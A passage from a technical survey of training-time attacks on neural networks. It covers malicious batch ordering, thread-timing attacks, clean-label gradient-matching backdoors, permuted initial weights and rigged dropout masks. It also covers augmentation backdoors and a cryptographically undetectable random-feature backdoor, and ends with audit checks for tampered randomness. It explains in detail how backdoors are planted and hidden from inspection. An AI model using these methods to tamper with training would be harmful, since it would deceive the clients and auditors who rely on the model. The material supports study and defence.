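However, batch normalisation can't explain every loss. The AGNews classifier had a layer that averaged word representations, followed by three fully connected layers, and its published description mentions no batch normalisation. It still lost 25 to 34 points under three of the four reshuffling orders.

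The learning rate may also have contributed. For CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default. Adam's first update changes almost every weight by about the learning rate, and 0.1 is larger than any starting weight that Xavier initialisation would give a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. Shumailov and colleagues tested other settings and concluded that the attack works only if the learning rate is high enough, which agrees with the theory. The unusual CIFAR-10 setting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the CIFAR-100 network also collapsed, and it was trained using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, a common choice for ResNets.

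### One malicious epoch

Shumailov and colleagues also tested an attack on the tenth epoch alone, shuffling the data honestly in every other epoch. Several orders undid much of the network's progress. The most damaging order filled each batch with images from a single class, which an attacker can do using only the labels, without a surrogate model. After a low–high reordering in epoch 10, accuracy was still 3 points lower at epoch 100, after about 140,000 more honest updates.

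This is better evidence that order itself can do lasting harm, plausibly because the malicious epoch moved the weights to a region from which honest training reached a worse minimum. Lost variety and distorted running averages are less plausible causes, because replaying old crops and rotations for one epoch in a hundred removes very little variety, and honest batches would replace the distorted averages within a few dozen updates.

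The size of the lasting effect is uncertain, though. With a high learning rate, test accuracy can change noticeably from one epoch to the next, so a 3-point difference at epoch 100 may partly depend on when training stopped. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show whether this drop in accuracy is typical.

A victim who notices the sudden drop can limit the damage by reloading the weights saved after epoch 9. If they treat it as ordinary instability and continue training, recovery may use most of the remaining computing budget.

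### Control through thread timing

An attacker can also influence the sequence of updates without touching the data or the random numbers. In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues (2020) attacked asynchronous training, in which several threads of a program update the same weights without waiting for one another. Each thread reads the weights, computes a gradient and then applies it, by which time other threads may have changed the weights.

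The operating system decides when each thread runs. An attacker who controls it can let a thread compute a gradient, pause it, and resume it many updates later. The update then becomes

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η · ∇L̂_i(θ_{k−τ})

where the attacker chooses the delay τ. The gradient would have reduced the loss at the old weights but may increase it at the current ones. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues used malicious scheduling to reduce accuracy or bias the network towards a chosen class.

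The attack also works against training inside a secure enclave such as Intel's SGX, which protects a program's memory from the rest of the computer but lets the operating system schedule its threads. A secure random generator and a verified dataset would not prevent it. Synchronous training removes this vulnerability by fixing the weights at which each gradient is computed.

### Choosing the first hundred examples

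*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a much smaller change to the order can have a measurable effect. They trained a simple network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and chose only which examples came first.

The attack targets a weakness of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero. Those weights stop learning from the data, and the unit is called dead. Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to cause this by lowering the weights of a chosen layer early in training.

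The attacker has full access to the network and the data, and fills the opening positions one at a time from a pool of 5,000 examples. To test a candidate for the next position, the attacker resets the network to its initial weights, trains it on the examples chosen so far followed by the candidate, and adds up the weights in the target layer. After testing every unused example, the attacker keeps the one that gives the lowest sum. As published, the procedure needs about 25 million trial updates to choose 100 examples. Saving the network after each choice would reduce that to about 500,000.

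The table shows test accuracy, in percent.

| Examples placed first | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96 | 95.45 | 95.93 |
| 20 | 93.02 | 94.77 | 95.39 |
| 50 | 92.73 | 94.20 | 95.67 |
| 75 | 91.95 | 93.77 | 95.27 |
| 100 | 92.06 | 93.82 | 95.04 |

With 100 chosen examples, final accuracy was 0.89 percentage points lower, or 89 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. All the attacked networks kept improving overall, and five epochs are too few to tell whether they would have caught up.

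Li, Qiu and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same seed, and don't claim statistical significance. A larger attack didn't always lower final accuracy more, since the network with 50 chosen examples ended with higher accuracy than the one with 20. A few runs with different honest shuffles would have shown how unusual a difference of 0.9 points is. They report only accuracy, so the results don't show whether more units died.

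An attacker searching through 32-bit seeds could expect to match only the first two of the 100 examples, and so has to set the order directly.

Adding data reduced accuracy far more than changing the order. When Li, Qiu and colleagues added 200 artificial images, all labelled as the same digit, most of the networks had an accuracy of about 86–88% after five epochs, even though the training code shuffled all the images without manipulation. Poisoning 0.3% of the data therefore typically reduced accuracy about ten times as much as choosing the first 100 examples.

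### Repeating the same order

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux describes an experiment in which the order of the training data determined whether a network learned at all. The task was addition modulo 9,973, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 9,973, so 9,000 + 1,000 gives 27. LeDoux trained a small Transformer on 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs, in batches of 256, for up to 5,000 epochs. The initial weights, data and settings were the same for all four orders tested.

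| Order of the pairs | Test accuracy | Seeds tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder modulo 99, same every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 487 | 5 of 6 generalised |
| Random, same every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 | 6 of 6 generalised |
| Fresh shuffle every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | 1 |
| Sorted by correct answer, same every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs | 1 |

The network memorised every training pair with fresh shuffling but could hardly solve new ones. When the pairs were sorted by answer, it scored only 0.02% even on the training pairs, close to chance. Each answer has about 30 training pairs, so a sorted batch covers only eight or nine neighbouring answers, and the next batch pulls the network towards different ones. An attacker needs only the labels to produce this order, as with the single-class batches on CIFAR-10.

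The order also affected how the network solved the problem. A network can do modular addition by representing numbers as combinations of waves. When LeDoux sorted the pairs by remainder modulo 99, the strongest wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973/99 rounded to a whole number. The same frequency appeared with all six seeds, although each gave a different set of training pairs. No individual pair contains that information, so the network must have learned it from their order.

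LeDoux also estimated how much of the gradient depended on order. From the same saved weights, he ran three more epochs with different shuffles and treated their average gradient as independent of order. The remaining, order-dependent part accounted for 83–89% of the gradient's size under all four orders, including 87% with fresh shuffling. Order-dependent contributions were about equally large in every run, which fits his view that the outcome depends on whether they cancel or add up.

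An attacker might not need full control of the permutation to repeat a random order, because resetting the shuffle's generator to the same seed before every epoch would be enough. A programmer could also do this by accident, and in this experiment the mistake would have raised test accuracy from 0.30% to 99.5%.

The effect was much smaller when the network had enough data. When the training set for addition modulo 97 contained about a quarter of all pairs, networks trained with fresh shuffling also learned to solve new pairs. Those trained with fixed orders learned only about 20% faster, a figure based on a single seed. LeDoux also points out that almost any fixed order of these numbers contains periodic patterns that help with modular addition. Fixed orders of photographs or text may not have this advantage.

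The experiment does not separate the order of the batches from their contents. Under a fixed order, the same 256 pairs share an update in every epoch, while a fresh shuffle changes both the groups and their sequence. Keeping the batches fixed but shuffling their order each epoch would show which of these matters. The comparison uses only one run with fresh shuffling, so more seeds would also help. LeDoux, an independent researcher, has published his code and trained weights and estimates that others could check the main results on one graphics processor in under 36 hours.

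### Model size and the number of epochs

The largest network in the loss-ranking and ordering experiments was ResNet-50, with about 24 million weights. LeDoux's Transformer had about 8 million, and the largest of the training sets contained 300,000 examples. None of these experiments tested a malicious order on a large language model.

The loss-ranking attack would need changes to work on language model pretraining, which usually goes through most of its text about once. An attacker who only watched during the first epoch would have little or nothing left to reorder. They could instead rank the documents in advance with an existing language model, if they had access to the stored text, or sort only the documents waiting in the loading queue. Fine-tuning often lasts several epochs, so the original attack would suit it better.

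Large batches would also weaken simple reordering, though not reshuffling, because random batches of 32 examples differ from one another almost six times as much as random batches of 1,024.

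## Planting backdoors through chosen batches and other random draws

The malicious orders in the previous experiments mostly made networks less accurate. An attacker can also use the random choices in training to teach a network one hidden behaviour without changing its ordinary accuracy.

Attackers usually plant such a backdoor by adding its trigger, the pattern that activates it, to some training images and labelling those images as their target class. Anyone who inspects the training data can find those images. Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors using only clean, correctly labelled images.

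### Imitating a poisoned batch

In plain SGD, a batch affects the weights only through its average gradient. Two batches with the same average gradient produce the same update, even if they have no image in common. The attacker therefore prepares a poisoned batch X̂, complete with trigger and false labels, but never serves it. Instead, they look for a batch X of clean training examples that makes this distance as small as possible:

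‖∇L̂(X̂; θ_k) − ∇L̂(X; θ_k)‖²

Both gradients are taken at the current weights θ_k. An attacker with access to the network can calculate them directly, but an attacker without access has to use a surrogate model.

Finding the best set of images is intractable, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random candidate sets and kept the one whose gradient was closest to that of the backdoored data. The attack worked best when ordinary images made up as much as 30% of a malicious batch and chosen images made up the rest.

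A rough match can be enough. Write g† for the poisoned gradient and g for the clean one. A small update along g changes the loss on the poisoned batch by about −η g·g†, so the network moves towards the backdoor whenever g·g† is positive. The squared distance expands to

‖g† − g‖² = ‖g†‖² − 2g·g† + ‖g‖²

With no update, g would be zero and the squared distance would be ‖g†‖². Any clean batch that gives a smaller squared distance must have a positive g·g†, so the network learns something about the trigger from it.

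### How many candidates a close match takes

Shumailov and colleagues also estimate how many random batches an attacker must try to get a close match. For a single weight, suppose the batch gradients follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To come within ε of g† with probability at least 1 − p, the attacker needs about

n ≈ ln p / ln( 1 − (2ε/σ) · φ((g† − μ)/σ) )

candidates, where φ is the standard normal density. With p = 0.05 and ε = 0.1σ, that is about 60 batches if the target is one standard deviation from the mean, and about 3,400 if it is three.

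Larger batches make the search harder because their gradients vary less. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 halves σ, so a target that was one standard deviation away becomes two away. For the same absolute tolerance, the attacker needs about 140 candidates instead of 60.

The number of weights matters far more, because one batch has to match all of them at once. If ten weights vary independently and each target is one standard deviation from that weight's mean, a random batch matches all ten with probability 0.048^10, and the attacker needs about 4 × 10^13 candidates. The published formula for several weights gives only about 106, which is the number needed for each weight to be matched by at least one candidate, even if a different batch matches each weight.

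The published estimate also requires the clean gradients to vary in every direction. For example, if every clean gradient has the form (x, 2x), none can equal (1, 1), and the nearest is (0.6, 1.2), at a distance of 0.45. The same problem arises in large networks. VGG16, the image network in the backdoor experiments, has more than 14 million weights, but the gradients of 50,000 fixed images span at most 50,000 directions, so an exact match is generally impossible however long the attacker searches.

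The attack's success must then come from partial overlap. If the attacker ranked 300 random batches by g·g† alone, the best one would score about 2.9 standard deviations above average, however many weights the network had. Shumailov and colleagues expect the attack to become more effective on larger datasets, which offer more examples to choose from.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Shumailov and colleagues trained VGG16 normally for ten epochs and then fed it malicious batches. The paper gives the number of these batches as 10 in one place and at least 80 in another, but reports that most networks had learned the trigger after three to five batches.

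They tried two triggers, a flag-like pattern across the whole image and a set of nine white lines that erases the top part. Each affects 30% of the image. The table shows trigger accuracy, the percentage of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. Guessing would give 10%. The ± figures are standard deviations across target classes.

| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
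|---|---|---|---|
| Honest batches | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Openly poisoned images | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Clean images, flag, access to the network | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Clean images, flag, surrogate only | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Clean images, white lines, access to the network | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
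| Clean images, white lines, surrogate only | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

The paper's summary gives trigger accuracy as 91% with access to the network and 68% without, but the first figure is for batches of 32 and the second for batches of 128. Without access, accuracy is 35 points lower at a batch size of 32 and about one point lower at 128. With standard deviations near 20 points, the surrogate results show no clear trend with batch size. With access, trigger accuracy falls as batches grow, as the sample-size estimate would suggest.

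The choice of trigger affects the attack's success at least as much as the attacker's access to the network does. With the white lines as the trigger, even an attacker who could see the network's gradients made it predict the target class on only 22–34% of images.

The attack hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. When an attacker with access to the network used the flag and batches of 32, test accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% for honest training. At the two larger batch sizes, accuracy was slightly higher than for honest training. Openly poisoned images lowered accuracy more, to 73.3% at a batch size of 32.

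However, a trigger that affects 30% of a picture would be obvious to anyone who looked at it, so the results provide little evidence about small or subtle triggers. Shumailov and colleagues describe their method as controlling what the network decides when it makes a mistake on inputs far from its training data. The flag also causes other mistakes. In the surrogate attack with batches of 32, the network mislabelled 79% of the images with the flag but assigned only 56% to the target class, so at least 22% received some other wrong label. The published results include only one baseline for the two patterns, so it is hard to tell how often the flag alone would cause mistakes in a normally trained network.

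The same method can change a model's prediction for a single image without any trigger. After ten clean epochs, Shumailov and colleagues trained the networks on batches whose gradients approximated that of one randomly chosen image with a false label. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 predicted the false label after three to five batches, MobileNet after about ten and VGG-16 after about 50. No network lost more than 10% accuracy.

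### Why the attack uses repeated examples

The published attack needs batch replacement, because it adds chosen images to the normal supply. Under a permutation, using an image in a malicious batch removes it from the rest of the epoch. At a constant learning rate, the η term is the same for every order, so the remaining batches tend to undo the effect of the chosen ones. An attacker might avoid this by serving the chosen batches at the end of training, but Shumailov and colleagues did not test that. Under batch reordering, the attacker could choose only from the 1,563 existing batches.

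Choosing a seed gives an attacker even less control, though perhaps not a negligible amount. To get three consecutive batches that are each as good as the best of 300, an attacker would need to try about 300³ = 27 million seeds, well within the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds. Five such batches would take about 2.4 trillion, far more than 32 bits allow. Even the shorter search would take a lot of computation, because the attacker has to calculate gradients for each candidate. Later training could also erase the effect.

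Gradient matching can also help a dishonest trainer forge the record of a run, which matters for proofs of honest training.

### Rearranged initial weights

An attacker can also target random draws other than data order. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, attacked the initial weights by permuting them before training. The layer keeps the same numbers, so its mean, variance and histogram look normal. But the new arrangement reduces the network's effective capacity, which lowers accuracy and lengthens training. Prabhu and colleagues point out that such attacks require only limited knowledge of the architecture and none of the training data.

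In a layer of 512 ReLU units, each with 512 inputs from an earlier ReLU layer, about half of the 262,144 starting weights are negative. The attacker can rearrange these weights so that roughly half of the units have only negative incoming weights. Because the inputs are never negative, these units are dead from the first update if the biases start at zero, which leaves the layer with about half its units.

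Grosse and colleagues warn that a harmful arrangement could also arise by chance and go unnoticed, since users check the variance of the initial weights but typically ignore their order. That may be true of mild cases, but in the example, an unmanipulated draw gives a particular unit 512 negative weights with probability 2^−512. An attacker searching through 32-bit seeds would not find even one such unit, and so must set the weights directly.

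This attack reduces the network's performance but does not plant a backdoor. An attacker with full control of the initial weights can do more than permute them, for instance by starting from a network that already has a backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how much later training changes the weights.

### Chosen dropout masks

With dropout at a rate of 0.5, the software sets about half of a layer's outputs to zero during each update and doubles the rest. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) studies an attacker who can choose which outputs to drop but can't change how many are dropped or alter the remaining values. Someone who checks the layer's inputs and outputs will see only results that ordinary dropout could have produced.

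A crude choice achieves little. When Yuan and colleagues always dropped the outputs for the first half of the images in each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. Three more selective attacks did much more harm:

- Drop the largest outputs. These carry most of the information that separates the classes, and the weights behind them receive no gradient, so the network learns almost nothing.
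- Drop every output for images of a target class. The part of the network after the dropout layer then never sees that class. This requires the labels.
- Set aside a tenth of the layer's units and let them see only a few images, all from the target class. They learn to vote for that class whatever the input. After training, the software stops using dropout, and their votes bias every prediction.

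The table shows the results in percent. The target class was aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and apples in CIFAR-100. Recall is the share of the class's images that the network classifies correctly, and precision is the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

| Dropout | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Recall | Precision | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 82.8 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 60.9 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
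| Largest outputs | 10.5 | – | – | 1.0 | – | – |
| Target class | 74.4 | 0.0 | – | 59.7 | 0.0 | – |
| Separated units | 81.3 | 95.0 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 98.0 | 47.1 |

The last row needs the most caution because it reports one selected run, while the other rows are averages of five. For the separated units, Yuan and colleagues chose the run that best preserved overall accuracy, arguing that an attacker could also repeat training and keep the best result. The fall in precision from 81.7% to 47.1% therefore compares a selected attack with an average honest run. On MNIST, the same attack lowered precision only from 97.9% to 95.6%.

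The CIFAR-100 figures show how precision can fall sharply without changing accuracy. The test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 are apples. The honest network recognises 80 of the apples and mislabels about 18 other images as apples. The attacked network recognises 98 apples but mislabels about 110 other images. Those 92 extra errors can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the 18 extra apples recover some of that. Anyone relying on the network to recognise apples would notice the change, but a check of overall accuracy alone would miss it.

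The separated units need very little training. On CIFAR-10, they received only about six images during the whole run. Training them on more target-class images strengthened the bias but soon lowered overall accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also built a version that does not need labels. It groups the layer's inputs by similarity and treats a large enough group as a class, but the attacker cannot choose which class.

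The attacks depend on a high dropout rate in a layer close to the output. All the experiments targeted the last dropout layer. Networks recovered from the first attack when the rate was below the default of 0.5, though on CIFAR-100 they recovered only at a rate of 0.1. Models trained without dropout are not exposed to these attacks.

As with the initial weights, an attacker has to do more than choose a seed. An honest mask at a rate of 0.5 drops all 512 outputs for a given image with probability 2^−512, and the second attack requires this for almost every image of the target class in every epoch. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could blame chance, since honest dropout might have selected the same units. That defence is plausible for a single unit, but a complete record of the masks would refute it. They think keeping such a record would take too many resources.

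### Chosen augmentations

Augmentation is a convenient place to insert a backdoor because it is meant to change the images. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) presents three backdoors that an attacker can insert through augmentation, with PyTorch code for each.

The random draws alone might be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose the software rotates every training image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and the attacker reserves the steepest clockwise angles, about one draw in thirty, for pictures of trucks. In CIFAR-10, a tenth of the images are trucks, so about a third of the trucks get a steep clockwise angle in each epoch. The attacker can adjust the other draws to keep the angles as a whole evenly spread. Every angle is within the permitted range and every label is correct, but only trucks get a steep clockwise tilt during training. The network may learn to use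 the tilt as evidence of a truck, which would make rotation a trigger.

An attacker who controls the augmentation code can also add a pattern to the images. This is ordinary data poisoning, except that the stored dataset remains clean, so a hash of the dataset would not reveal it. A secure random number generator would not prevent it either, because the code does not have to use the numbers it receives.

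### Tampered random features

The attacks above leave traces that a suitable check could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for one type of model, an attacker can avoid leaving such traces. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody can detect the tampering in a reasonable amount of time, even with access to all the weights.

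They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but the company could still sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval.

The model in question uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It has one hidden layer, which training never changes. For an input x, the classifier computes

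h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

Each g_i is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, one for each value in the input x. The term ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the matching value in x. The offset b_i is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the output weights w_i.

The attacker first picks a secret vector ω, which is zero except at a few randomly chosen positions. They then draw each g_i from a distribution that looks normal, except that ⟨g_i, ω⟩ is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Everything else follows the prescribed algorithm.

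To change the classifier's answer on any input x, the attacker submits x + ω instead. If ⟨g_i, ω⟩ = k + ½ for a whole number k, then

cos(2π(⟨g_i, x + ω⟩ + b_i)) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i) + π(2k + 1)) = −cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

For example, if ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i = 0.1, the feature is cos 36° = 0.81. With ⟨g_i, ω⟩ = 2.5, it becomes cos 936° = −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the trained output weights are.

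In practice, ⟨g_i, ω⟩ misses the half-integer by up to a small distance τ. With m features and output weights scaled to a total length of 1, these misses can shift the sum by up to a constant times √m · τ. The attack works on every input whose sum is further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that all valid inputs meet this condition, and the attacker can make τ as small as necessary.

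### Why the features look random

If ω changes s input values, its length is 2√s. When s = 10, the length is 6.3, so ⟨g_i, ω⟩ would follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 6.3 if the features were honest. The tampered values have the same overall bell shape, but lie in thin bands one unit apart. In every direction perpendicular to ω, the tampered features follow an exact normal distribution. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points form parallel layers.

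Anyone who knows ω can see the layers immediately, but along most other directions the data look like an ordinary bell curve. Standard tests compare means, variances and correlations, or search for a direction in which the data spread unusually far. The pancakes have almost no irregularities of either kind.

The security of the backdoor rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). A solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a list of normal random numbers. Either z is uniform between 0 and 1, or

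z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

for a secret direction u, a fixed scale γ and a small random error e. The task is to tell which. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that an efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe this to be hard even for quantum computers, and have built a large family of encryption schemes on it. The features in the attack are essentially the y values for which z falls near ½.

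The theoretical basis has since become firmer, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues note in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). In 2022, Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and others derived the hardness of CLWE directly from that of ordinary learning with errors, a problem cryptographers have studied for longer. The assumption remains unproven, as do almost all assumptions in practical cryptography.

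### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box inspector gets the training data and the whole model, including the features g_i and the output weights. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient white-box inspector can distinguish a tampered model from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

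The proof shows that an inspector who could recognise backdoored models could be used to solve CLWE. Given a set of features that may be either honest or tampered, one would train the output weights on them as usual and give the resulting model to the inspector. The inspector's answer would reveal which kind of features they were, and telling the two kinds apart would solve CLWE.

Measuring accuracy on test data is also an efficient inspection, so a tampered classifier must do almost as well on new data as an untampered one, and inputs that activate the backdoor by chance must be extremely rare. The generalisation guarantee therefore still holds, but the parameters lack integrity because untampered randomness would not have produced them.

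The result also limits certificates of robustness. Suppose honest training always gave a classifier whose answers no small change to the input could flip. In the tampered version, adding ω to the input flips every answer. An efficient check that passed the honest classifier and rejected the tampered one would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. An efficient check that never certifies a vulnerable classifier must therefore also fail to certify nearly all the honest ones.

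Inspecting a finished model therefore cannot, in general, replace trust in the randomness used to train it. A proof that the learner ran the right program on the right data cannot replace that trust either, unless it also covers the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply those numbers, require a proof that the learner sampled them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly.

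The theorem concerns an attacker who can set the random features directly. It does not apply if the declared procedure computes them from a 32-bit seed and the client repeats that calculation. For a given ω, 1,200 honest features all fall within 0.001 of a half-integer with probability 0.002^1,200, or about 10^−3,239. No choice of ω and seed could realistically produce such features, so an attacker who can choose only the seed cannot plant this backdoor.

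### A working implementation

Collins and colleagues built the backdoor in Python with only two standard numerical libraries. Their main test used 64 input values, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples, and the trigger changed 10 of the input values. Accuracy was 68.8% with the backdoor and 68.4% without it.

In the first version, adding ω changed 86.9% of the answers. The software had set too loose a tolerance, τ = 0.1, which gives √m · τ = 3.5. With τ = 0.001, √m · τ falls to 0.035, and adding ω changed 99.8–99.9% of the answers. A random false key changed about 49% in each case.

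The last figure confirms that the backdoor depends on the key, as Collins and colleagues intended. It also means that these classifiers were not robust to begin with, since someone without the key could change about half of their answers with a random shift. The key makes the change reliable, which matters to someone who wants a particular answer on a particular input.

Collins and colleagues compared the tampered and honest models with six statistical tests, three on the features and three on the models' behaviour, and found no significant difference. They repeated the comparisons at ten combinations of settings, with up to 128 input values, and got the same result. These tests make the construction more credible but do not measure its hardness, as the researchers stress. CLWE becomes hard as the number of dimensions grows, and they chose small dimensions for convenience. None of the six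 tests searched for the secret direction, which a specialised method might find at this size.

### How far the theorem reaches

Most neural networks are not random-feature models, because SGD changes the random initial weights in every layer. The backdoor would work in these networks only if the hidden structure survived that training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it would, and Collins and colleagues did not test it. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, relies on a different hardness assumption and also keeps the hidden layer fixed. Neither result involves the order of the training data, so the theorem does not show that batch-order backdoors are undetectable.

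The trigger ω is small only relative to the changes that naturally fool a classifier. With 10,000 input values, those changes have a length of around √10,000 = 100, while ω might change 100 values and have length 20. But ω always has length 2√s, where s is the number of values it changes, so each of those values moves by about 2 on average. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, most of the shifted values would be impossible. Collins and colleagues note that the construction assumes inputs that still make sense to the model after the shift.

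Using the backdoor can also expose it. The attacker adds the same ω every time, so anyone who has both an original input and its altered version can subtract them to recover the key. They can then activate the backdoor themselves or calculate ⟨g_i, ω⟩ for every feature. Finding over a thousand half-integers would be overwhelming evidence of tampering. Collins and colleagues suggest that even a log of submitted inputs might reveal the repeated shift.

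A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still try to disable it, for example by training the model a little more after delivery. The effect of this on tampered random features is unknown. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that can survive any amount of further training by gradient descent. It builds a check for a secret digital signature into the network, but planting it requires changing the model itself as well as the random numbers.

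Another option is randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. For outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a shift of length a can change the average by at most e√2 · a/σ. Smoothing can also add up to 2Lσ√D of error, where D is the number of input values and L is the fastest rate at which the true answer changes with the input. For Collins and colleagues' ω, which has length 6.3, keeping the change below 1 requires σ ≈ 24, and the added error could reach 390L. By these worst-case bounds, smoothing is useful here only if the true answer hardly depends on the input. The client also has to guess the length of ω, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a longer one.

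The smoothing noise is a random draw. Prabhu and colleagues cite an attack that alters this noise and makes a model appear certifiably robust when it is not.

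## Checking a finished run for tampered randomness

An auditor can check how a model's training used random numbers if the trainer kept records. The useful records are the data, the code, the seeds, a log of which examples went into each batch, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). These records need not be large. For example, a complete batch log for 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 takes 20 megabytes at four bytes per image.

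### Replaying the shuffle

Because a PRNG is deterministic, the auditor can run the recorded seed through the same shuffling code and check that the result matches the log exactly. Seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so an order that an attacker built for their own purposes will almost certainly match no seed. Prabhu and colleagues measured 0.01 milliseconds for PyTorch to shuffle 1,000 items, so replaying the shuffles for 100 epochs of 50,000 images should take well under a second.

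The auditor has to use the same generator as the original run, which varies by framework. According to Prabhu and colleagues, PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on CPUs and Philox on GPUs. JAX requires users to supply a seed, while Keras defaults to the fixed string "global_seed". PyTorch also draws other random numbers from its main generator, so one extra random call before training can change every later shuffle. Logging the integer that seeds each epoch's shuffle avoids this problem.

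If nobody recorded the seeds, the auditor may be able to recover them from the order log. Suppose it takes ten microseconds to start the Mersenne Twister from a seed and compute the first few positions of the shuffled order. One processor core can then try all 2^32 seeds in about 12 hours, comparing each result with the start of every logged epoch. If no seed matches an epoch, its order did not come from that shuffle.

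Replay can't detect a seed that the attacker chose, because the software did use that seed. It also can't detect a false log. If hostile storage code swaps the images, the requested positions will still match the seed, so the log has to identify the images that reach the network, for example by recording a hash of each one.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes how to test a log against the checkpoints. A network tends to memorise the examples it has just trained on better than the rest. The auditor samples examples that the log places shortly before a checkpoint and counts how many have a memorisation score above the median for all examples. If 60 of 100 do, the probability of a count that high by chance is about 3%. For 600 of 1,000, pooled over several checkpoints, it is about 10^−10.

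This test can show that the network recently trained on the listed examples, but not the order in which it saw them between two checkpoints. Every example appears in every epoch, so with one checkpoint per epoch the test can't detect a false permutation. To make detection possible, the trainer would have to save several checkpoints per epoch.

Replay also works for other random draws, such as dropout masks. The auditor can regenerate honest masks from the seed and needs only a hash of the masks used in each update, rather than the full record that Yuan and colleagues thought would take too many resources. For 156,300 updates, 32-byte hashes take 5 megabytes, although computing them would slow training.

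The auditor can regenerate the initial weights in the same way. Without a seed, the auditor can use a statistical test instead. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes one to rule out a network that had already trained on private data. Such a test must examine how the weights are arranged, because the attack by Grosse and colleagues only rearranges them. In a unit with 512 incoming weights, honest initialisation makes about 256 negative, with a standard deviation of 11. A unit whose weights are all negative is therefore more than 22 standard deviations from the average.

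### Counting how often each example appears

An ordinary shuffle uses each image exactly once per epoch, so each image should have been used 100 times after 100 epochs. Any other count suggests batch replacement. The main innocent exception is a loader that discards an incomplete final batch, which would leave out 16 CIFAR-10 images per epoch.

This check can detect a small backdoor attack. Ten malicious batches with about 22 chosen images each add only 220 uses to the 5 million in the run, but each extra use raises an image's count above 100. If the declared procedure samples with replacement, random variation hides those extra uses, because honest counts have a standard deviation of 10 and the most frequent of the 50,000 images would typically appear about 145 times.

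Counting how often each example was used doesn't reveal batch reordering or reshuffling, because both use every example equally often. Shumailov and colleagues give this as one reason simple countermeasures are difficult. The check is more useful if it counts hashes of the images after augmentation, because an attacker who replays stored batches repeats their crops and rotations exactly, which untampered augmentation would rarely do.

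### Testing the order against loss and class

An auditor who has no seed to replay can test whether the order of the training examples looks random. In an untampered shuffle, an example's position is independent of its difficulty and class.

To check whether batches were ordered by difficulty, the auditor ranks them by average loss and calculates the correlation between rank and position in the epoch. Over N batches, a random shuffle gives an average correlation of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.025 for 1,563 batches. A fully sorted epoch has a correlation of +1 or −1, about 40 standard deviations from 0.

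The oscillating orders that Shumailov and colleagues used can pass this test because hard and easy batches alternate, which keeps the average difficulty about the same throughout the epoch. The auditor can detect these orders by correlating each batch's rank with that of the next batch.

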